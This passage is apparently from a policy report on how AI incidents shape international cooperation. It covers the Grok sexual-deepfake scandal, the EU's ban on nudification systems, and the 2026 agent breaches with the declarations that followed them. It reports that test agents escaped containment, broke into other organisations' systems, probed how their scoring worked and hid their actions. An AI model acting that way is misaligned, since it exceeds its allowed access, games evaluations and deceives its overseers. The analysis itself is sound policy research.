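Agreements prompted by demonstrations are probably at an indirect disadvantage. Demonstrations have so far led governments only to less demanding forms of cooperation on AI, which are easy to drop when an election or a new competitor changes political priorities. Harm seems to help governments accept binding duties, though WannaCry and Fukushima show that it often fails to. A demonstration also becomes less persuasive if no disaster follows, as the sceptics' argument about GPT-5.5 illustrates. But companies release stronger models every few months,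 so a government that ignored one demonstration will soon see another.

The institutes have lasted better than the declarations. The British one survived a change of government, a new name and the retreat in Paris, and in April 2026 it could run its own tests of Mythos. The British government therefore had independent evidence of the danger, whereas in November 2025 governments outside the investigation had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign. It is impossible to judge after a few months whether the G7's new information sharing will last as long, especially since the breaches of summer 2026 soon gave governments other reasons to continue it.

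## Sexual images made with Grok and the response of regulators

Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexual images of real people, some of them children. Unlike the possible harm from Claude Mythos, this harm had already happened. Joint action should have been easier than after WannaCry, because the victims lived in many countries, governments widely condemned the images, and nobody suspected a foreign state.

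### What users made, and how much of it

xAI had built Grok into X, the social network that Musk also owns. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. With a short written request they could remove a person's clothes or change the pose, and Grok posted the result on X. The targets ranged from Sweden's deputy prime minister to a child who had taken a selfie before school, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

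Although making these images was malicious use, regulators acted mostly against the company. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the company had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. Vergnolle cites a press report that the company's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent and people who looked 18 or younger in 2 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). A Google AI model judged the ages. The New York Times (2026) reviewed nine days of Grok's posts and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41 per cent, contained sexualised images of women.

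The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 as sexualised, and applied that share, 65 per cent, to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in total.

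CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children, covers two more days and uses a broad definition. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that underwear or swimwear was enough for an image to count, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess consent. Some of the three million may therefore be images that their subjects wanted. Musk, for example, reposted a picture of himself in a bikini.

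The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. If the sample was random, the true figure could be between roughly 18,500 and 27,500, not accounting for mistakes in judging age. Even the lower figure is more than one image a minute.

### What regulators did, and when

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X a week after the feature appeared. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the dates of Ofcom's first steps. The European Commission issued an order the same week, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. For several other countries, the sources give only the date by which an authority had acted.

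| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X how it is protecting British users and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| Week of 5 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | The company restricts the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | The company adds technical limits on undressing people in photos |
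| By 22 January | Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States have started investigations |
| By late January | Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok, the first countries to do so |
| By mid-February | India has demanded compliance reports, France has widened an existing inquiry, and California's attorney general has sent a cease-and-desist letter |
| 23 February | 61 data protection authorities issue a joint statement |

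French authorities also raided X's offices in Paris, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content. Most of these authorities acted before the large estimates appeared on 22 January, evidently in response to what anyone could see on X.

The formal investigations have been much slower. By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional view on whether X broke the law. The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission has so far fined two companies under the act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing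 to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, which it fined in December 2025 for other failings.

### Separate action and coordination

National authorities took nearly all of these actions separately, each applying its own law in its own territory. The clearest example of coordination is the statement of 23 February. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, organised it through its enforcement working group, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026) lists authorities from Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland among the participants.

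The EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) opens by expressing concern about image generators built into widely used social media platforms and about harm to children. The opening does not name Grok, but these concerns leave little doubt that the images made with Grok prompted the statement. However, it was only a joint statement, and many of its signatories were independent regulators that could not commit their governments to anything.

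It is harder to tell whether regulators shared evidence, since they may do so in confidence. In its October update, Ofcom says it used its own formal powers to gather information and does not mention a foreign partner. Police have a permanent channel for urgent requests under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only between its parties and for particular kinds of help. The channel could help police find a user abroad, but it would be of little use for making a company redesign a product.

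The EU went furthest. Its governments and Parliament adopted a common rule with heavy fines. They could do this within months because they had a shared legislature that was already considering a suitable bill.

### How the EU came to ban such systems

The bill was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on sexual images, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026.

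Parliament announced in mid-January, at the height of the controversy over the Grok images, that it would push for a ban, according to Eunews, and 57 of its members called for one. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal". Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* also links the ban to the scandal.

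The politicians were less explicit about Grok than the journalists. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that Michael McNamara, who helped to lead Parliament's work on the bill, called the ban something that citizens expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes him as saying in June that nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". Neither remark mentions Grok, and Eunews reports his view that the problem went beyond it. He had good reason to say so, because a law aimed at one company would have been easy to attack.

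There is still a strong case that Grok led to the ban. Websites with sexual deepfakes already existed, but six weeks before the new feature appeared, the Commission had not proposed a ban. The scandal created pressure for one, and the Omnibus was a bill that lawmakers could amend at once, which broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that lawmakers rushed the ban and should instead have used the AI Act's own procedure, in Article 112.

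The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban forbids companies to sell an AI system in the EU for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also forbids them to sell a system without reasonable safety measures against such use, and it covers those who deploy the systems too. The requirement for safety measures is the part that matters for a general chatbot like Grok, which nobody sells for making such images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes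 amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The rule will cost most of the industry very little. An earlier draft exempted companies that had taken measures to restrict such images (Insurance Journal, 2026). Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who worked on the bill, told Tech Policy Press that most providers already had safeguards and would pay almost nothing to comply (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The low cost probably made agreement much easier, as it had for the duty to warn after Chernobyl.

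EDRi complains that the ban still lets companies in the EU export AI systems that they may not sell at home. It also thinks the Omnibus weakens the AI Act overall, partly because it delays duties for high-risk systems. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions were the best answer when the Commission had not yet enforced the existing ones against X. She adds that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. Governments that agree the images were wrong could therefore still disagree about punishing an American company for them.

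### Did the response fail in an easy case?

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) argues that the Grok case shows what happens when AI is ungoverned. Governments already agreed in principle, because child sexual abuse material is not protected speech anywhere. They were also concerned enough to react within days. But each could act only within its own jurisdiction, and xAI responded by blocking the images in places where they were illegal. By this argument, if governments cannot do better than this when they agree, they will do worse with AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks.

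The article proposes a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, that would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when harm caused by AI crosses borders. Governments would also sign notification agreements that set a minimum duty to respond that every party could meet under its existing laws.

According to CCDH's figures, children appeared in under 1 per cent of the sexualised images Grok produced. The rest showed adults, often in swimwear, with or without their consent. National laws differ much more on such images than on sexual images of children, so governments would have had to negotiate a common standard before they could cooperate on most of the images.

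Faster notification would not have helped much either, because the images were public and regulators knew about them almost at once. Regulators lacked legal power, sometimes even in their own countries. Ofcom could not investigate how people made images in the standalone Grok service, because British law only partly covers chatbots. The proposed duty to respond would not have given regulators this power, because it requires a government to do only what its laws already allow.

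National governments also got the company to restrict Grok by applying pressure separately, without any treaty. The company limited the feature to paying users on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, and restricted it further two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom says the company also limited the standalone service after the two held discussions, despite the gap in the law. Bans evidently gave governments something to bargain with, as some countries lifted theirs after the company had added safeguards, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

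Several governments and much of the public were pressing the company in the same two weeks, so it is difficult to say whose pressure worked. It is also unclear how far the number of images fell, because CCDH and AI Forensics both stopped counting before the first restriction. The changes were incomplete. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Reuters found that Grok went on making sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Some of the later limits apply only to people with British internet addresses.

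Just Security therefore overstates its case when it says nobody effectively stopped Grok, but it is right that country-by-country limits are weak. A treaty was less urgent than after Chernobyl because a government can block Grok at its border, whereas none could block the fallout. However, a block in Malaysia does not stop a user elsewhere from using Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo and sending the image to her colleagues.

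Pressure from a national government also depends on the target being a known company with business to lose. Many nudification sites are harder for regulators to reach than X. On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The only one that seemed to be offline was under Estonian law, and so within the EU's reach.

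## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the declarations that followed

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack real organisations, so the breaches count as malfunctions, unlike the use of Grok to undress strangers in images, where users intended the harm. In September the leaders of about 20 countries referred to such breaches when they called for controls on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Among the AI cases, these breaches are the most plausible example of a malfunction leading governments to act together. But neither text is binding, and the United States and China signed neither.

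### What the agents reached

The best-documented breach was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems when hundreds of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

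*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the agents tried to hide their actions when they went beyond their tasks. According to the same article, OpenAI confirmed in September that software built on its models had targeted another website before Hugging Face.

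Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. According to CNA, a configuration error had given the AI internet access. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Meta revealed that its AI had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and Google has also admitted a breach.

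The Australian case took much longer to come out. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York on 23 September that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. It is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting, which is the only part a duty to report would shorten.

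In 1986 Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl for itself. Australia apparently had no independent warning of the breach, even though the intruder was in one of its own systems. A government in this position depends on a foreign company to notice the breach and admit it.

The breaches were easier to attribute than WannaCry because the developers admitted responsibility. No government had to accuse another, and nobody suspected a spy agency, which probably made it easier for America's allies to respond together. But it also meant that any response would mainly target American companies, which gave the US government a reason to oppose one.

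### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission as the first signatories. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

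The leaders write that advanced AI has recently bypassed the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no company or victim. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach as an example of what they meant, and the leaders' description fits it closely.

They make three demands. Companies should test their models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee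 AI development* (News, 2026).

More testing before release, which the leaders demand, would not have prevented these breaches. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models also escaped during tests. If companies contain their tests poorly, more testing could cause more breaches. Independent evaluators might help if they also inspected the test environment, but the leaders do not specifically ask for that.

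*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how quickly the appeal came together. Støre texted an invitation to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney was also discussing AI with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and has proposed a global "technology stability" body. Leaders and their aides told the journalists they considered the United States reluctant to address the risks. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

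The organisers therefore seem to have expected to go ahead without the United States. That made it possible to agree on a text quickly, since nobody had to negotiate with the government most likely to object. But the companies whose models caused the known breaches are American, and the signatories can do little to regulate what those companies do inside the United States.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. China did not sign either, but The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. Its absence may have had more to do with who organised the appeal than with oversight itself.

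### The Security Council on 23 September

France called a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and international security for 23 September. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The council therefore heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked.

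Delangue told the council that Hugging Face had also used AI to defend itself. The company relied on a Chinese model to counter an American company's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. That reliance is a practical argument for some contact between the two countries on AI security, but it could equally be an argument for loosening the restrictions on American models.

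Several speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of such incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Altman called for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, and for secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could tell each other about new threats. Amodei's proposals included international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

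Companies rarely ask to be required to report their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic may have done so because they had already disclosed breaches and would lose little if competitors had to do the same. They may also have preferred a reporting rule to stricter limits on what they could build.

The governments remained divided. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that bodies like the council should focus on sharing best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, by which he meant an American project to make Western supply chains less dependent on China.

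Kratsios's position allowed for some exchange of information, and in the same week the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had made a broader appeal on 22 September, urging the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and cooperate on testing.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, later suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like its approach to climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and procedures and add more specific duties later. Cautious governments could join early, but agreeing on the later duties would be harder.

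### What the Paris Declaration added

Macron held a remote meeting on 9 November. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, the participants included the prime ministers of Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, as well as Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States did not sign the resulting declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

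| | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries at first, plus the European Commission | Nine countries |
| Companies | None | Nine, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Recent breaches | Described without names | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework for evaluation; non-sensitive results made public |
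| Incident reporting | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents | Signatories see value in agreed classification and timely sharing, including by companies |
| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, also for training and internal use |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None proposed; possible "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |
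| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists. Germany and Australia signed the first text but not the second. This need not mean that they disagreed with it, since Macron's meeting was small and the declaration remained open to others. The second list changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Its list of agreed points also lacks the word "verification", which the Dutch version includes.

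Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris after staying out of the September appeal. The proposed institution is a more likely reason for their earlier absence than opposition to international action, since France had called the Security Council meeting. In Paris, the signatories left safety standards to "competent national authorities", which allows each government to keep its own system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

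Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. The November declaration met much of that objection by covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI, though Britain also had a different prime minister by then.

The September appeal briefly covers incident reports, but only those shared among governments. That would have done little for Australia, because another government could not have passed on information that only OpenAI had. The Paris text also covers reports from companies to governments and from one company to another. It includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could mean a test in which an agent escaped but did not reach anyone else's systems. Governments could learn a good deal from such near misses,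 much as NORAD could have learned from the Soviet false alarm of January 1978.

The commitment is much weaker than this coverage suggests. The section opens with a promise that governments, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But in the passage on reporting, they only "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company that kept a breach secret for three months could argue that it had not broken any specific promise.

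Unlike the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the Paris Declaration has no deadline for a warning, no list of facts to report and no permanent contact point. It also does not define "serious", though a classification of incidents would help if the signatories agree on one.

Other promises are easier to check. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. If an AI company did not voluntarily disclose a breach, these channels might be the quickest way for a government to learn of it.

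### Did the breaches cause the declarations?

The citation test gives a clearer result than it did for Chernobyl or the hotline, because the leaders describe the breaches in the September appeal itself. Another clue is that Australia's Albanese, one of the first signatories, signed eleven days after his government learned of the Medicare breach and two days before he made it public. So at least one signatory had direct experience of the problem that most readers of the appeal did not know about.

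The Paris Declaration does not mention the breaches, but some of its wording is hard to explain without them. Developers promised ways of shutting down models "including during training and internal use". Governments thinking only of products on sale would have had little reason to add this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The signatories also treat "AI control incidents" as common enough to need reporting and classification.

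The main rival explanation is that governments were responding to industry warnings, which the leaders also cite, right after the breaches. According to A News, Støre told the Norwegian news outlet VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from representatives of AI companies. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* instead gives the trigger as reports about the worrying abilities of new AI systems, a description that could cover both the breaches and the demonstrations.

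The timing of the leaders' appeal fits the warnings better than the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and a safety executive at the company, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10 per cent. Days later Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. The leaders published their appeal about two weeks after Coxon's warning, but more than two months after the attack. After Chernobyl, by comparison, the IAEA's board ordered the drafting of two agreements within a month. The opening of the General Assembly also gave the leaders a convenient date.

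However, the warnings were probably related to the breaches. Amodei suggested that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, partly so that they could report incidents of AI misbehaviour. Predictions that developers will lose control of their models are also easier to believe when hundreds of agents have just escaped from a test. News of the breaches continued after July. OpenAI confirmed the attack on another website, and Australia learned about the Medicare breach, in the same month that the leaders signed.

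Hardly any of the proposals were new. The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and Guterres had long wanted global governance of AI. The Paris signatories trace their work to the G7's Hiroshima process and the company commitments made in Seoul. G7 leaders had pledged closer coordination on frontier AI at Evian in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Stargardter. Governments mostly took up ideas that were already available, as Kingdon's account would predict.

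The comparison with 2023 most weakens any strong claim that the 2026 breaches caused governments to cooperate. Governments produced the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 without any breach, and both the United States and China signed it. Fewer countries signed after the malfunctions of 2026, and the two most important, the United States and China, were not among them.

The retreat from AI safety in 2025 had made political conditions less favourable, and warnings alone might not have reversed this. Most likely, the breaches made the September warnings credible, and the warnings and the UN meeting determined when leaders acted. The breaches probably also explain why the declarations that followed address incident reporting and unreleased models, topics with no close precedent in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

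The breaches less clearly explain why each government took part. Kenya, Moldova and Sierra Leone had no known breach of their own. They may have cared more about the parts of both texts that covered access to scientific expertise and to the benefits of AI.

### The objection that the texts bind nobody

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the September appeal does not create an agency, define the levels of AI ability at which states should meet, or set up a mandatory testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of this. Libnanews similarly notes that in Paris, the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. Even the White House's voluntary, purely domestic accord with AI companies now has dates, such as January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls, according to CNA (2026).

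Matthias Spielkamp, who heads AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. The EU and the American government could act now, he says, by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks. He thinks the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison and companies faced fines in the billions.

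Spielkamp is right that national enforcement would be faster. The Grok case showed that regulators can get a company to change a product within two weeks, although their formal investigations then dragged on. But the breaches are hard to prosecute under criminal law. Laws against hacking usually require intent to gain unauthorised access, and in a malfunction nobody intended it. Prosecutors would have to rely on negligence or on product safety rules, which differ from country to country. The United States would also enforce such laws only if its government wanted to constrain its leading companies.

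The declarations may still be useful as preparation. The IAEA's guidelines on accident reporting were also voluntary until Chernobyl led governments to turn much of them into treaties. If the Paris signatories agree on how to classify AI incidents, later negotiators would have something similar to work with. So far the signatories have much less than the IAEA had in 1985, since they have not agreed on when to warn or what to report. Their measures could also stay voluntary, as happened with measures adopted after Fukushima.

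The companies' signatures partly make up for the absence of the US government's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted commitments that their own government would not endorse, and they can carry out many of them without its permission. The commitments therefore reach developers more directly than a treaty among countries without major AI companies would. But the nine companies that signed do not include Meta and Google, which had also admitted breaches, or any Chinese developer. Nobody has the authority to check whether the nine keep their commitments.

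Publishing test results might have more effect than the wording on incidents. The signatories want to use existing networks, including the network of AI safety institutes, to compare methods and results. A repository that the institutes maintain could continue even if heads of government lost interest, as they did after Bletchley.

### Calls in Brussels and plans for the G20

On 1 December, EU ministers meeting in Brussels called for more international cooperation on AI safety. Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should take a common position and initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories developing advanced models. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to have an important role in shaping safety frameworks. Her Estonian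 colleague, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, stressed the need for a shared understanding of dangers such as AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons.

Support in the EU seems to be growing but is far from uniform. Only eight of the 27 member states were among the first signatories in September, and Hungary was not one of them. At the Brussels meeting, Poland's representative talked about investment and automated defence against cyberattacks, and the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading AI developers. A government can want both a safety agreement and a stronger domestic industry, but France's position in 2023 suggests that wanting a stronger industry may weaken support for an agreement.

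The ministers' calls are also poor evidence that breaches had an effect, because UA.News links the calls to new warnings from Anthropic, including an essay in which Amodei argued for slower development. The company had also reported theoretical flaws in encryption technology meant to protect data from quantum computers. This finding counts as a demonstration because nobody is known to have used the flaws to cause harm.

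Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI that year, according to Stanciuc. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. At the Paris meeting, Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. He wants to combine international standards with the use of AI on problems such as cancer and dementia, which may make the plan more attractive to governments that worry about missing AI's benefits.

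The G20's advantage over the Paris group is that the United States and China are both members, though either could block or dilute a text. American opposition alone would probably defeat a British proposal for an international regulator. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A common classification of AI incidents would be another modest starting point. The Paris signatories have already said they want one, Washington has accepted the need for warnings in its dealings with Beijing, and Fu has called for cross-border cooperation on emergencies.

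## The United States and China agree to warn each other of AI incidents

Neither the United States nor China joined the declarations that followed the agent breaches, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. No other AI case has led the two rivals to a joint measure aimed specifically at incidents. The agreement contains very little detail, and neither government seems to have published anything by early December on how the channel would work.

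### The Geneva talks and the gap after them

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments' accounts of the meeting differed mainly in the complaints they reported. The White House said American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the UN should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

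The Geneva meeting probably had more to do with a general improvement in relations between the United States and China than with anything AI had done. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* describes regular military talks, held under a 1998 agreement, about avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. These talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, a month before the Geneva meeting.

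The United States and China held no publicly known second round of AI talks until September 2026. Biden left office eight months after the Geneva talks, and the two countries fought a trade war in 2025. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, calls the September 2026 talks the first AI dialogue, which suggests that little of the Geneva process had survived.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the clearest results concerned trade, including a joint Board of Trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits. The specific promises on AI date from September, so any agreement on AI in Beijing was probably general.

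### What each government announced in September

On 7 September AFP asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm that AI talks with the United States would take place within weeks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to ifeng's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). The talks took place in New York on 20 September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes eight hours behind closed doors at JPMorgan's headquarters. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke for the United States. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

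The White House published the agreement in a fact sheet late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two measures the next day.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
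| Next round | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Agenda | Bessent later added testing before release and human control over important decisions | No specific topics |
| Wider governance | The dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN should have the central role |

The two accounts agree on everything the governments promised. The different names are unlikely to matter, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could cause trouble if one government later argued that the term covers only the most powerful systems and that a breach by an ordinary agent need not be reported.

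The disagreement about wider governance is more serious. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote the warning about global governance soon after the summit. On 28 September a foreign journalist raised the opposite concern, asking the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position. The journalist said that China had favoured a broad approach that included ethical guidelines, but that the new arrangement seemed closer to the limited one the United States wanted, focused on safety and warnings. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

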